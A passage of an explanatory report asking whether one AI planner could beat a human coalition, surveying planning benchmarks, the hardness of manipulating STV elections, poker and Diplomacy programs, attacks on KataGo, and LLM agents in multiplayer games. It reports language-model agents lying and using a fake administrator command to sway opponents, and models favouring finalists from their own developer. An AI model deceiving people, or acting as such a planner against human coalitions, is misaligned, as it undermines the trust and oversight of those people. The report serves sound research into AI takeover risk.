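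*Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* (Sinha, Geist and Mahajan, 2026) tested even simpler plans. Its agents have one to four memory states, and an agent with one state reacts only to its latest observation. The table compares scores at horizon 100.

| | Tiger | Box pushing | Mars rovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | −4,622 | −121 | −123 |
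| Sinha and colleagues, no memory | −123 | 2,229 | 253 |
| Sinha and colleagues, best result with memory | 152 | 2,421 | 254 |
| Koops and colleagues | 171 | 2,434 | 234 |
| Upper limit | 206 | 2,453 | 266 |

The best plan found for the box-pushing problem earns at least 99% of the highest possible reward. The best one found for the tiger problem earns at least 83%, and nobody knows how much of the remaining gap is a shortfall in the plan and how much comes from an upper limit set too high.

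### Why long horizons can be misleading

These problems have features that make long horizons easy, so the results are less remarkable than they look beside a NEXP-completeness theorem. Aras and colleagues point out that the best three-step plan for the tiger problem earns 5.19 and returns the team to its starting position. Repeating that plan 33 times and listening once more, which loses 2 points, earns about 169.3 over 100 steps, compared with 170.9 for the best plan in the table. In 2007, a three-step plan that took under four seconds to compute was therefore enough to get most of the performance at horizon 100. This shortcut relies on the problem resetting every three steps, which an intelligent opponent is unlikely to allow.

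The larger benchmarks are easy for a different reason. In box pushing and the Mars problem, where rovers coordinate visits to sites of interest, agents with no memory come close to the upper limit. Memoryless agents do badly only in the tiger problem, which has just two states. Sinha and colleagues conclude that the big problems aren't as hard as researchers thought, and call for new ones in which agents need memory to do well.

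A planner still has to find these simple plans, and the obvious method, improving one agent's policy at a time while holding the others fixed, often fails. Sinha and colleagues illustrate the problem with two agents who earn 2 if both choose their first action, 6 if both choose their second, and −10 if they differ. Suppose each starts by choosing the first action 90% of the time. For either agent, the first action then earns 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 10 = 0.8 on average, and the second earns 0.1 × 6 − 0.9 × 10 = −8.4. Both therefore settle on the first action and earn 2 instead of 6.

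Their solver first gives extra weight to good outcomes. If it averages eˣ instead of the reward x, the first action scores about 6.7 and the second about 40, so both agents switch. The solver then gradually returns to the ordinary average. It also changes policies only partway at each update, so that the agents keep exploring. Removing either or both of these features cut the box-pushing score at horizon 100 from 2,352 to below 800. Sinha and colleagues tuned the settings for each benchmark and reported the best of five runs, so a planner facing an unfamiliar problem might do worse.

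Other solvers depend on more explicit structure. *Scalable Solution Methods for Dec-POMDPs with Deterministic Dynamics* (2025) presents a solver for large problems where neither the results of actions nor the observations are random, as in some route planning for robots. That assumption would rarely hold against people who are trying to be unpredictable.

These experiments differ from a conflict with a coalition mainly in team size. The standard benchmarks have two agents, and Seuken and Zilberstein's polynomial running time holds only for a fixed number of agents. Two box-pushing robots have 16 joint actions and 25 joint observations, while ten robots would have about a million joint actions and ten million joint observations. *Optimally Solving Simultaneous-Move Dec-POMDPs* (2024) reduces some of the computation by having a central planner choose one agent's rule at a time instead of searching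 through every combination of rules. Each choice takes time polynomial in the size of a table of possible joint histories, but that table can grow exponentially with the number of agents and the horizon.

The benchmarks also have no opponents. They test how well a computer can plan for a small team in a fixed world, so they are better evidence about a planner coordinating two copies of itself than about one trying to beat a hundred people.

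### Voting rules that were supposed to resist manipulation

Elections are the longest-running test of whether computational hardness can protect a group. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that under any reasonable voting rule with at least three candidates, a voter can sometimes get a better result by lying about their preferences. In 1989 John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick suggested that voters might as well be honest if working out the right lie is computationally infeasible. They proved that one obscure rule is NP-hard to manipulate, and Bartholdi and James Orlin soon proved the same for single transferable vote (STV), which Ireland uses to elect its president.

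When STV elects one winner, each voter ranks all the candidates. If nobody has a majority of first choices, the candidate with the fewest is eliminated, and those ballots pass to the next candidate on each. This repeats until someone has a majority. For example, 15 people might vote on candidates A, B and C:

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | A | B | C |
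| 4 | B | C | A |
| 2 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |
| 1 (the manipulator) | B | C | A |

If everyone votes honestly, A has 6 first choices, B has 5 and C has 4. C is eliminated, two of C's ballots pass to A and two to B, and A, the manipulator's last choice, wins 8 to 7. If the manipulator puts C first instead, A has 6, C has 5 and B has 4, so B is eliminated. B's four ballots pass to C, the manipulator's second choice, who beats A 9 to 6.

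Three candidates allow only six possible ballots, so a manipulator who knows the other votes can try every ballot. Ten candidates allow about 3.6 million, which a computer can still try easily. The NP-hardness proof for a single manipulator therefore requires the number of candidates to grow without limit. Planning for a group is also easy if the number of candidates is fixed and every vote counts equally. With 100 manipulators and three candidates, only the number casting each of the six ballots matters, so there are about 97 million combinations to check. If votes carry different weights, as shareholders' votes do, planning for a group is NP-hard even with three candidates.

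Vincent Conitzer, Tuomas Sandholm and Jérôme Lang found a method much faster than trying every ballot. In each round, the manipulator's ballot can either save the candidate who would otherwise be eliminated or let them go. If it saves them, it keeps counting for that candidate until they are eliminated, so the manipulator has no choice to make in the next round. The number of branches for m candidates is therefore at most the number for m − 1 plus the number for m − 2. This bound follows the Fibonacci numbers, growing by a factor of about 1.62 with each added candidate. It is 89 branches for ten candidates but over 10²⁶ for 128, so the worst case is still infeasible.

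### What happened when a computer tried

Walsh (2010), in *An Empirical Study of the Manipulability of Single Transferable Voting*, improved this method and ran it on 1,000 elections at each setting, with up to 128 voters and 128 candidates. The program either found a ballot that made a randomly chosen candidate win or proved that none existed. This was easy in almost every election. The table shows the average effort when all rankings were equally likely and there were as many voters as candidates.

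| Voters and candidates | Steps in the search | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 13 | 0.01 |
| 32 | 55 | 0.09 |
| 64 | 963 | 3 |
| 128 | 159,221 | 177 |

A calculation that takes three minutes on an old desktop computer does little to protect an election from manipulation. The number of steps does rise steeply at the largest sizes, though. Going from 64 candidates and voters to 128 of each multiplied it by 165, or about 8% per extra candidate and voter. If that rate continued, an election with 256 of each would take the same machine about two months. The earlier paper *Manipulability of Single Transferable Vote* (2009) conjectures that one manipulator can easily do the calculation for any STV election with up to about 100 voters and candidates, and doubts that people could rank more candidates than that.

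The searches took longest when there were many voters and many candidates, but in those elections a single voter could hardly ever change the result. Each voter's small influence was the main protection for the large elections, and more computing power wouldn't help a manipulator overcome it.

A group of manipulators has more influence than a single one. Walsh tested groups whose members all cast the same ballot and found that a group of about √n members could make a randomly chosen candidate win roughly half the time, where n is the number of other voters. Larger groups also needed less computation.

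The √n appears because random votes typically leave a gap of about that size between two candidates. With 10,000 voters, the gap is around 100 votes, and a group much smaller than that usually can't close it. Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein proved that, under most rules that award points by rank, groups much smaller than √n almost never succeed as elections grow, while much larger groups almost always can. Lirong Xia and Conitzer showed that under many other rules, including STV, a group is also usually either too small to change the result or large enough to do so easily, which leaves only a narrow range of sizes where hard cases might be common.

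### Theorems about typical elections

Ehud Friedgut, Gil Kalai and Noam Nisan proved a version of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem that covers typical elections and not only the worst ones. It applies to voting rules for three candidates that treat the candidates alike and are far from letting one voter dictate the result. If votes are uniformly random, then for at least one voter, replacing the honest ballot with a random one gives that voter a better result with probability at least a constant divided by n, where n is the number of voters. With 1,000 voters, this could be around one time in 1,000. A voter who knows the other votes can test a random ballot before submitting it.

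Elchanan Mossel and Miklós Rácz later removed the requirement that the rule treat candidates alike. That requirement had excluded, for example, committees that need a two-thirds majority to change an existing policy. They proved that, with three or more candidates, if a rule is far from every rule that nobody can manipulate, the share of random elections open to manipulation is at least one over a polynomial in the numbers of voters and candidates.

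This undermines the hope that a voting rule could work like a good cipher, which an attacker has only a negligible chance of breaking. But the theorems don't show that a useful lie is easy to find whenever one exists, and a manipulator may still fail in 999 elections out of 1,000.

Defenders of the 1989 idea can also object that real votes aren't uniformly random. Uniformly random votes make almost every large election close, and the √n threshold depends on that closeness. If one of two candidates leads by 52% to 48% among 10,000 voters, the gap is 400 votes, and at the same percentages it grows in proportion to the electorate. Real voters also influence one another and share opinions, so hard elections might be common in practice even if they are rare among random ones.

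Walsh tested this objection first on correlated votes, generated by a model in which the second voter has a 50% chance of copying the first. Manipulation became even easier to compute, and the computation needed rose by only about 0.1% per extra candidate. Walsh then used real rankings from ten teams of scientists choosing among 32 spacecraft trajectories for NASA and from a university hiring committee. Manipulation was easy to compute here too, but the real datasets were small, and Walsh created the larger elections by reusing voters and duplicating candidates. The results are therefore decent evidence against the objection for committees, but weaker evidence against it for large electorates.

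An earlier experiment by Walsh did find hard cases. It used the veto rule, under which each voter votes against one candidate, and gave voters different weights. Manipulation became hard to compute when the votes were highly correlated and the election was finely balanced. Adding one voter whose vote was unrelated to the others made manipulation easy to compute again.

### When an opponent chooses the problem

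In all three sets of experiments, researchers picked the problems or generated them at random, and nobody was trying to make the planner's task hard, whereas a coalition might. People can design problems to defeat particular solvers, as Savani and von Stengel did with their games, and cryptographers routinely create problems that they expect all solvers to fail on. We therefore can't infer from a success rate on GAMUT or box pushing how a planner would do against opponents who look for its weak points.

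Deliberately making a real conflict computationally hard is probably much more difficult than designing a hard game in theory. In Walsh's veto elections, one stray voter was enough to remove the hardness, and a large coalition would have many stray members. Using a cipher to choose moves doesn't help much either. A planner without the secret key can't predict the moves, but it can still treat them as chance events and find a good response without breaking the cipher.

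The planner may also be able to choose which problem to solve. If it can look for openings in many places, it only needs to recognise an easy case that matters, even if it couldn't solve a typical one. A manipulator who could vote in 1,000 elections might concentrate on the few that a single vote can swing. How much this helps depends on how much the easy cases are worth, which none of these experiments measured.

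## Game-playing programs against several opponents

Game-playing programs, unlike the solvers in the experiments above, face opponents who are trying to defeat them. They have still beaten top players at games far too large to solve exactly. Most of these games have only two sides. The main exceptions are six-player poker and seven-player Diplomacy.

Strong programs combine several methods to cope with the size of a game:

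- Abstraction replaces the game with a smaller one that treats similar situations or actions as the same.
- A precomputed strategy, or blueprint, tells the program roughly what to do in every situation. Programs usually work it out by self-play, which means playing copies of themselves.
- Look-ahead search examines the next few moves in more detail during the match.
- Learned evaluation uses a neural network to estimate how good a position is, so the search doesn't have to continue to the end of the game.
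- Models of human play predict what people will do, using records of their past games.

### How Pluribus prepares

*Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) describes Pluribus, a program that plays six-player no-limit Texas hold'em. Each player holds two private cards, and five shared cards appear over four rounds of betting. Players take turns to fold, match the highest bet or raise it. Everyone starts each hand with $10,000 and can raise by almost any whole number of dollars.

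In the last round, there are about 2.4 billion strategically different combinations of private and shared cards. The blueprint sorts them into 200 groups, averaging about 12 million combinations each, and plays every combination in a group the same way. A nine-high straight and a ten-high straight might share a group. Pluribus also ignores most bet sizes, because a bet of $201 is hardly different from one of $200. It considers between one and 14 raise sizes, depending on the situation, which leaves about 665 million possible betting sequences.

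Pluribus computes its blueprint strategy by self-play, using regret matching to shift towards actions that would have done better in earlier hands. This took eight days on one 64-core server, which Brown and Sandholm estimate would cost about $144 at cloud prices.

The blueprint is too coarse to beat professionals, so Pluribus mostly follows it in the first betting round and computes a finer strategy during play in later rounds.

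### One decision, step by step

Suppose three players remain when the first three shared cards appear. The pot is $900, an opponent bets $600, and Pluribus has to respond.

Pluribus starts by estimating what each player might hold, keeping a probability for each of the 1,326 possible pairs of private cards. It also keeps a set of probabilities for its own hand, representing what an observer would believe about its cards. It updates all these probabilities at the end of each betting round, assuming that everyone has played by Pluribus's own strategy. If that strategy raises 90% of the time with a pair of aces and 10% of the time with some weak hand, a raise makes the aces nine times as likely relative to the weak hand as they were before.

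Pluribus then builds a small game that begins at the start of the current betting round. It treats every card combination in the current round separately but sorts those in later rounds into 500 groups per round, and it includes only a few bet sizes. If $600 isn't one of them, Pluribus adds it and solves the small game again. The small game starts at the beginning of the round rather than at the $600 bet because the opponents may have been following a different strategy from the one Pluribus assumed.

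The small game stops at the next round of cards or after a second raise, whichever comes first, so Pluribus needs a value for each stopping point. A chess program can assign a number to a position, but this doesn't work with hidden information, as Brown and Sandholm show with rock-paper-scissors. Suppose a program secretly picks first and assumes that its opponent will choose each option a third of the time. All three options then have the same value, so the program might pick rock every time. A real opponent would notice and switch to paper.

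To avoid this mistake, Pluribus lets each remaining player choose among four ways of playing the rest of the hand. One is the blueprint, and the other three are versions of it, one that folds more often, one that calls more often and one that raises more often. With three players, that makes 64 combinations. A predictable strategy will do badly against some of them, so the search moves away from it.

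Finally, Pluribus solves the small game by the same kind of self-play. It works out what it would do with every hand it could hold, so that its bets don't reveal its cards. It then picks an action at random, using the probabilities it calculated for its actual hand. The search takes between 1 and 33 seconds on two ordinary processors. Brown and Sandholm estimate that stopping the search early cut the computing power and memory needed by a factor of at least 100,000.

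Pluribus's methods don't guarantee an equilibrium. Regret matching is certain to approach one only in special games, mainly two-player zero-sum ones, and the program's estimates of opponents' cards can be wrong if they don't play as it would. With six players, an equilibrium strategy wouldn't guarantee good results anyway, so Brown and Sandholm aimed instead to beat strong human players consistently.

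### The poker match

Thirteen professionals, each of whom had won at least $1 million at poker, took part in the main test. Five at a time played against one copy of Pluribus, for a total of 10,000 hands over 12 days. They shared $50,000 according to how well they did.

Pluribus won an average of 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 25 thousandths. The big blind, a compulsory opening bet, was $100, so Pluribus won $4.80 a hand, a very high rate against players this good. These figures are corrected for luck, which Brown and Sandholm say cuts the variance by about a factor of nine. Even so, an ordinary 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to 97 thousandths. The result was statistically significant on their one-sided test (p = 0.028), so it is decent evidence that Pluribus was better than these players, but it doesn't establish by how much.

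In a second test, two professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus. The copies won 32 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 15. They couldn't collude against the human, because Pluribus plays a fixed strategy and has no information about who its opponents are.

The human players weren't allowed to collude either; Brown and Sandholm told them not to, and the rules of poker forbid it anyway. The professionals knew which player was Pluribus and could study its habits for 12 days, but five players who secretly shared their cards would have been a much harder test and much more like a coalition.

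Six-player poker also involves less interaction than we might expect from six players. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) points out that most players fold in the first round of betting, so a large share of hands quickly become contests between two players. It concludes that we don't know how well such programs would do if everybody stayed in. Folding also made the computation easier, since Pluribus could ignore hands that its opponents would already have folded.

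### Diplomacy without talking

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and whoever controls 18 wins. All players write orders for their units and reveal them at the same time. A player with 17 units and about 26 possible orders for each has roughly 10²⁴ possible combinations in a single turn. All units are equally strong, so an attack usually needs support from another unit, which often belongs to another player.

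*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes DORA, a program trained for the version of Diplomacy where players can't talk. DORA learned only by self-play, without records of human games. One neural network estimates how good a position is for each player, and another suggests promising moves. DORA considers only a few of these suggestions per player and finds an approximate equilibrium among them. Because good moves can be extremely rare, it also looks for ones it has missed by changing the orders of a few neighbouring units. In one position, only two of Austria's possible moves would stop a French attack, and a random guess would find one of them about once in a million tries.

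DORA was superhuman in a two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria. It scored 87% over 26 games against top players, or 78% after a correction for luck, even though the players could practise against it first.

The seven-player results were very different. Bakhtin and colleagues played one copy of a program against six copies of another. A winner takes the whole score, and the survivors split it in a draw, so a program as good as its opponents should average one-seventh, or 14.3%. DipNet imitates human players, while SearchBot adds look-ahead search to a model of human play.

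| Lone program | Six opponents | Lone program's average score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | DipNet | 22.8% |
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a second training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from the second run | DORA | 3.2% |
| Program trained from human games, then self-play | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| The same program | DORA | 3.2% |

DORA scored below average against six SearchBots, but a lone SearchBot did far worse against six DORAs. Two versions of DORA that differed only in their random starting point also did badly against each other. This is probably because each training run settles on its own conventions. For example, when two players want to take a province together, one has to attack while the other supports, but either can do either. If both attack, they block each other, and if both support, neither moves. A shared convention lets players choose the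 right roles without talking, but an outsider who doesn't know it will choose wrongly.

This is the lemonade game's problem of choosing between equilibria, and it is a weakness in an AI that has practised only against itself. Each of the six DORAs was playing to win, not as part of a coalition, but their shared habits were enough to beat a lone outsider heavily. A group of people with common habits could have a similar advantage over a program that didn't know those habits.

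However, the program can learn those habits. The version that started from human games scored 36.3% against six SearchBots, more than three times DORA's score. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) reports that the Hedge rule, when penalized for straying from human play, predicts people's moves at least as well as pure imitation does and plays much better.

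### Cicero and human negotiators

In full Diplomacy, players negotiate privately in pairs before each turn, and their promises are not binding. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues present Cicero, Meta's program for this version, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022). They argue that self-play without human data may fail to produce a program that cooperates well with people, even with unlimited computing power.

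Cicero first uses a network trained on 125,261 online games to predict what a typical person would do, given the board and the conversation so far. It then adjusts each prediction on the assumption that people want to do well but don't stray too far from normal play. It multiplies the network's probability for each action by e^(Q/λ), where Q is how much the action is worth, and rescales the results to add up to 1. A larger λ keeps the adjusted prediction closer to the network's original one.

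Suppose people choose A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time, but B is worth 0.1 more. The predicted probability of B is about 22% with λ = 1, 40% with λ = 0.1, and about 88% with λ = 0.03. Cicero repeats this calculation for all the players, because an action's value depends on what the others do.

Cicero also has to allow for deals between other players, whose private messages it can't see. It samples 1,000 combinations of the other players' moves and gives more weight to those in which the moves fit together as human players' moves tend to. It then chooses a good response to this weighted sample. A planner facing a coalition could use the same method to allow for secret coordination without examining every combination, if it had data on how people in such coalitions usually coordinate.

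Once Cicero has a plan, a language model writes messages that fit it. Filters remove messages that make no sense, contradict the plan or would reveal too much to an enemy.

Cicero played 40 games in an online league between August and October 2022, against 82 people who didn't know that one of their opponents was a program. It scored 25.8% on average, compared with 12.4% for the humans. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game, and second among the 19 who played at least five. This is strong human-level play, but not clearly superhuman. The games allowed only five minutes of negotiation per turn, which limited how much opponents could plan together.

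In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) tested whether Cicero's success came from planning or dialogue. They first ran 180 games among copies of Cicero in which only three of the seven could send messages. The best form of communication added about 0.2 supply centres, an effect too small to distinguish from zero, while playing as France instead of Russia added 2.8.

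Another 24 games had two to four people in each and copies of Cicero in the remaining seats. A copy of Cicero won 20 of them, but Cicero held 99 of the 168 seats, so we would expect it to win about 14 if all the players were equally good. Supply centres show the difference in skill more clearly. As Austria, Cicero ended with an average of 7.9 centres and people with 1.0, while as Italy the averages were 4.1 and 3.9.

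Cicero was less impressive as a negotiator. When it suggested a move that a person hadn't been planning, the person adopted it 10.9% of the time, compared with 21.1% when another human made the suggestion. This time the players knew that there were bots in the game, and by the end most could tell which opponents were bots. They also sent more deliberate lies to Cicero than to one another, though they had more Ciceros than humans to write to. So planning explains most of Cicero's results, and it was enough to win even when people knew they were playing bots. Newer language models may well negotiate better, but that is separate from how well Cicero planned.

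### Results from 2025 and 2026

Most of the later successes are in two-player games with a lot of hidden information. In Stratego, the most striking example, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, and a piece's rank usually stays hidden until it fights. There are about 1.4 × 10³³ possible arrangements, so a program can't keep a probability for each one the way Pluribus can for its 1,326 pairs of cards.

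DeepMind's DeepNash won 42 of 50 online Stratego games against people in 2022, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's new game AI is set to be a game changer*. *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) then introduced Ataraxos, which far surpassed top human players at a cost of a few thousand dollars. Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026) credits its success to a second neural network that guesses the identities of the opponent's hidden pieces. Ataraxos generates some likely arrangements of those pieces, simulates what would follow from each candidate move, and uses the results to choose a move.

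Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, by 15 games to 1 with 4 draws. According to the match archive, Ataraxos played a fixed strategy throughout, so Niemeijer could look for weaknesses from one game to the next. Ataraxos also won 38 of 40 games against challengers at the 2025 world championship, according to InternetUA's *ШІ Ataraxos переміг багаторазового чемпіона світу зі Stratego* (2026). It trained on 163 million games against itself, about one thirty-fourth as many as DeepNash.

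The same design has also worked in games with teams. InternetUA reports that it mastered Hanabi, a card game where all the players cooperate, and beat the best existing bots at dou dizhu. In dou dizhu, two players team up against a third without seeing each other's cards, which makes it a small example of an adversarial team game, a kind of problem that is very hard in the worst case. But the opponents were other programs, and the team had only two members.

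Brian Hu Zhang and Tuomas Sandholm reported Obscuro, a superhuman program for fog-of-war chess, in 2025. In this two-player game, players see only their own pieces and the squares those pieces could move to. Obscuro beat the world's best human player.

Generals.io is a fast online war game with a mostly hidden map. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a program for the two-player version in seven days on four graphics processors. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18, and came first in all ten weekly rankings during two months on the public ladder. Many people had the chance to learn how it played, though it played them one at a time.

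These results weaken the argument that hidden information or a huge number of possible moves protects people from a strong planner, but they provide little evidence about large numbers of opponents.

### Weak points in superhuman programs

A program can beat every human and still lose badly to an opponent trained against it. Bakhtin and colleagues showed this by training another program solely to beat their own two-player DORA. The exploiter won 90.5% of the time, and 85.8% when DORA did extra searching for good moves during play. DORA's strategy stayed fixed, so the exploiter only had to find a best response to it, which is much easier than learning to play well against everyone.

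In the best-known case, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues reported in 2022 that they had trained an attacker against KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. Their final version won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, though human amateurs can beat the attacker. It wins by getting KataGo to form a ring of stones and then surrounding the ring. KataGo doesn't detect the danger until it's too late. The same trick worked on other top programs. In 2023 the amateur player Kellin Pelrine used it to win 14 of 15 games against a KataGo bot without computer assistance during play.

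KataGo's developers responded by training it on examples of the attack. In 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues tested this defence and two others: training KataGo repeatedly against new attackers, and replacing its neural network with a different type. Some of these defences stopped the old attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with new variations on the ring. Developers could therefore block particular attacks but had not removed the underlying weakness, even though Go has simple rules and they could retrain KataGo as often as they liked.

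*Learning to Play* (2026) recounts that DeepMind's AlphaStar beat some of the world's strongest StarCraft players in 2018. But in 2019 Brown and Sandholm noted that people had learned to beat the leading StarCraft 2 and Dota 2 programs as they gained experience against them. Dota 2 has five players on each side, but Brown and Sandholm count it as a two-player game because teammates share a goal and can communicate freely.

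Exploitable gaps are therefore common, but finding one can take a lot of practice. The attackers for DORA and KataGo trained against copies of their targets. Niemeijer had only 20 games against Ataraxos and won one. A coalition could find a gap through practice if it had a copy of the AI, or if the AI repeatedly used the same strategy in public. Practice would help much less if the AI changed its strategy often or needed to win only once.

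The AI could also look for weaknesses in its human opponents' play. People have habits, so a program with enough records of their behaviour could train against a model of them, much as the exploiter trained against DORA.

### How close any match comes to a coalition

The table shows how far opponents could work together against the program in each test.

| Test | Sides | Could opponents work together against the program? |
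|---|---|---|
| Pluribus at poker | 6 | No, the rules forbade it |
| DORA at Diplomacy | 7 | Only through their moves, and they were other programs |
| Cicero in the 2022 league | 7 | Yes, but they didn't know it was there |
| Cicero in the 24-game retest | 7, of which two to four were people | Yes, but each person was playing to win alone |
| Ataraxos design at dou dizhu | 2 (one player against a pair) | Yes, but they were other programs |
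| Stratego, fog-of-war chess, Generals.io and Go | 2 | No, there was only one |

The 24-game retest of Cicero comes closest to testing people who team up against a program. The players knew about the bots and could talk to one another in private. But a game lasted about three hours, and the people had to break any alliance for one of them to win. At least three of the seven players were Ciceros, which left at most four people. The people in these tests had no shared reason to put stopping the program above everything else.

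A better test would give a few dozen people a common prize for beating one program, let them talk freely, and run for weeks. It would also have to let them do things the program's designers hadn't anticipated. In Diplomacy, a player has an enormous number of possible moves, but the rules define every possible order, and nobody can bring in an eighth country or switch off the computer.

Fixed rules also let a program practise. Ataraxos could play 163 million games because its developers had an exact simulation of Stratego, and Straka and colleagues' simulator runs at over 40 million frames per second. A planner in a real conflict would have to practise on an approximate model of the world, and a strategy that exploits errors in the model could fail against real people. This would limit the planner even with unlimited computing power. The coalition would have the same difficulty predicting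 the AI, unless it could get a copy to experiment on.

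## Language-model agents among many other parties

Language models such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT are more general than the game-playing programs. They learn mainly from text and can act as agents by sending messages and using software tools. They are probably a better guide to how an AI would handle an unfamiliar conflict.

An agent could do badly among many others because the problem is too hard to compute, because it lacks skill, or because it lacks information. Experiments can separate these explanations by changing one thing at a time. If a model fails at a task and then succeeds with better instructions, the task wasn't beyond its computing power. If it succeeds once it has the missing facts, the obstacle was information. To attribute failure to computational hardness, researchers would have to show that capable agents with all the relevant facts still fail, and fail more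 often as the problem grows. None of the studies below shows this, and several point to one of the other two explanations.

### Diplomacy against six copies of a small model

In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) had general-purpose models play full Diplomacy, including the negotiations, with no special training. Each model played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a small open model. Games ended by 1925 in the game's calendar. A player that lasted until then scored 25 points plus one for each supply centre it held, and winning early earned a bonus. A survivor with an equal share of the 34 centres would score about 30.

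| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI) | 41.2 ± 3.1 |
| Kimi-K2 (Moonshot AI) | 40.6 ± 3.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 39.5 ± 2.7 |
| Qwen3-235B (Alibaba) | 35.4 ± 2.1 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 (Mistral AI) | 31.1 ± 1.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B (Google) | 29.4 ± 1.0 |

The best models got much more than an equal share, though the ranges for the top few overlap too much to rank them. Their opponents were weak, and each played to win alone. Unlike Cicero, these models had no separate planning program, and the game rejected 6–14% of their orders as invalid.

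Smaller models often left their units idle, so Duffy and colleagues rewrote the prompts to push them to attack. Devstral-Small then won 9 out of 10 games as France, up from 3 out of 10. The model and the rules hadn't changed, so most of its earlier failures came from poor play, not from the hardness of the game.

In another of their experiments, all six other countries regarded Turkey as an enemy, and Turkey had one round of negotiation to change their minds. Appeals to reason, fairness or empathy achieved little. Lies worked 11% of the time, and a fake command from an administrator worked 31%. But Mistral-Small played all six opponents, so they had the same weaknesses, and most people wouldn't obey a fake command.

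### Poker, Werewolf and voting games

The largest public poker contest for language models has only two players at a table. *Game Arena* (2026) describes a tournament in which ten models play 900,000 hands in pairs. The two models play each series of deals twice with the cards swapped, which removes much of the luck.

Contests with more players have had far fewer games. In *Poker Arena* (2026), seven models played 50 tournaments of 20 hands each. Claude Opus 4.6 won 14 of them, about twice as many as expected by chance, and gained an average of 315 chips per tournament. The standard error is about 100 chips, so Opus 4.6 was probably better than the average player, but Grok 4, which came second with an average gain of 74 chips, may just have been lucky.

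*Interactive Benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar contest with six models and 5,000 hands. Gemini 3 Flash won the most, at 31.8 chips per hand, with a standard error of about 13. Grok 4.1 Fast won 27.9 and GPT-5 mini won 22.2, so the differences among the three could easily be due to chance.

These contests rank models against one another, so they can't show how close any of them comes to perfect play. Two-player limit hold'em, where bet sizes are fixed, is a better test because Michael Bowling and colleagues computed a nearly perfect strategy for it in 2015. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (2026) concludes that language models still struggle with the equilibrium reasoning and exploitation that professional play requires. Computers can already play this game almost perfectly, so the models' difficulty with it must come from a lack of skill.

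In Werewolf, villagers try to identify hidden werewolves through discussion and votes. Google DeepMind added the game to its public arena in February 2026, and Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top two places (Kelly, 2026, *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*). Rankings in such games can be misleading. *MINDGAMES* (2026) analyses a contest with 944 agents that included 6,214 games of Secret Mafia, a six-player relative of Werewolf. Some agents broke the rules so often that a high rank could partly reflect surviving other players' errors.

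Agent Island, a game modelled on the television show *Survivor*, comes closer to testing one strong player against a group. Seven models talk privately in pairs, make speeches and vote out one player at a time until two remain. The eliminated players then choose the winner, so a player that bullied others to reach the final may lose the last vote. *Agent Island* (Murphy, 2026) reports 999 games with 49 models. GPT-5.5 won 68 of its 152 games, or 45%, compared with the 14% that an average player would win.

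The other players could have voted out GPT-5.5 at any point, usually with only a few votes. But all the players had anonymous names, so the others could not identify the most dangerous opponent in advance. Some of the final votes may also have reflected favoritism, since OpenAI models were about 16 percentage points more likely than other models to vote for an OpenAI finalist.

### Predicting what other agents will do

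A planner that has to predict many others might ask what it would do in their place, but this works poorly when the agents need to make different choices. *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) found this with a simple test in which two copies of a model had to collect eight balls in ten steps without communicating. In one version, they got a ball only if both picked it at once. In the other, they got it only if just one of them did.

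The agents predicted each other's choice with over 90% accuracy when they had to pick the same ball, but with about 30% accuracy when they had to pick different balls. Two agents that reason in the same way might each predict that the other will take the red ball. Both then reach for the blue one, so both predictions are wrong.

More agents make this problem worse. If all of them choose independently using the same probabilities, Yuan and colleagues proved that the chance of N agents picking N different targets out of K is at most (1 − 1/K)(1 − 2/K)…(1 − (N − 1)/K). With eight targets, that gives:

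| Agents | Best possible chance that nobody collides |
|---|---|
| 2 | 87.5% |
| 5 | 20.5% |
| 8 | 0.24% |

More computing power can't raise these limits, because nothing distinguishes one agent from another. But the agents never collide if they are numbered and follow a simple convention, in which agent 1 takes the first ball, agent 2 the second and so on. Yuan and colleagues told agents to work out a division of labour from the shared scene and each agent's public role, instead of predicting what the others would do. Success across their tests rose from 71.1% to 99.6%. Both methods received the same inputs, so the improvement came from how the agents used them.

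Having several copies of a model check a prediction may not help much. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) tested this in Hanabi, where three observers tried to predict a teammate. If each observer were wrong 20% of the time and their errors were independent, all three would be wrong together only 0.8% of the time. Copies of the same model were wrong together far more often than they would be if their errors were independent. Using different models removed some of the shared errors, but some teammates were hard for every model to predict.

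In these experiments, models predicted other models. People in a coalition don't reason exactly like the AI, so it might be harder for the AI to predict them by examining its own reasoning, but they also wouldn't automatically mirror its choices.

### Teams of agents with one aim

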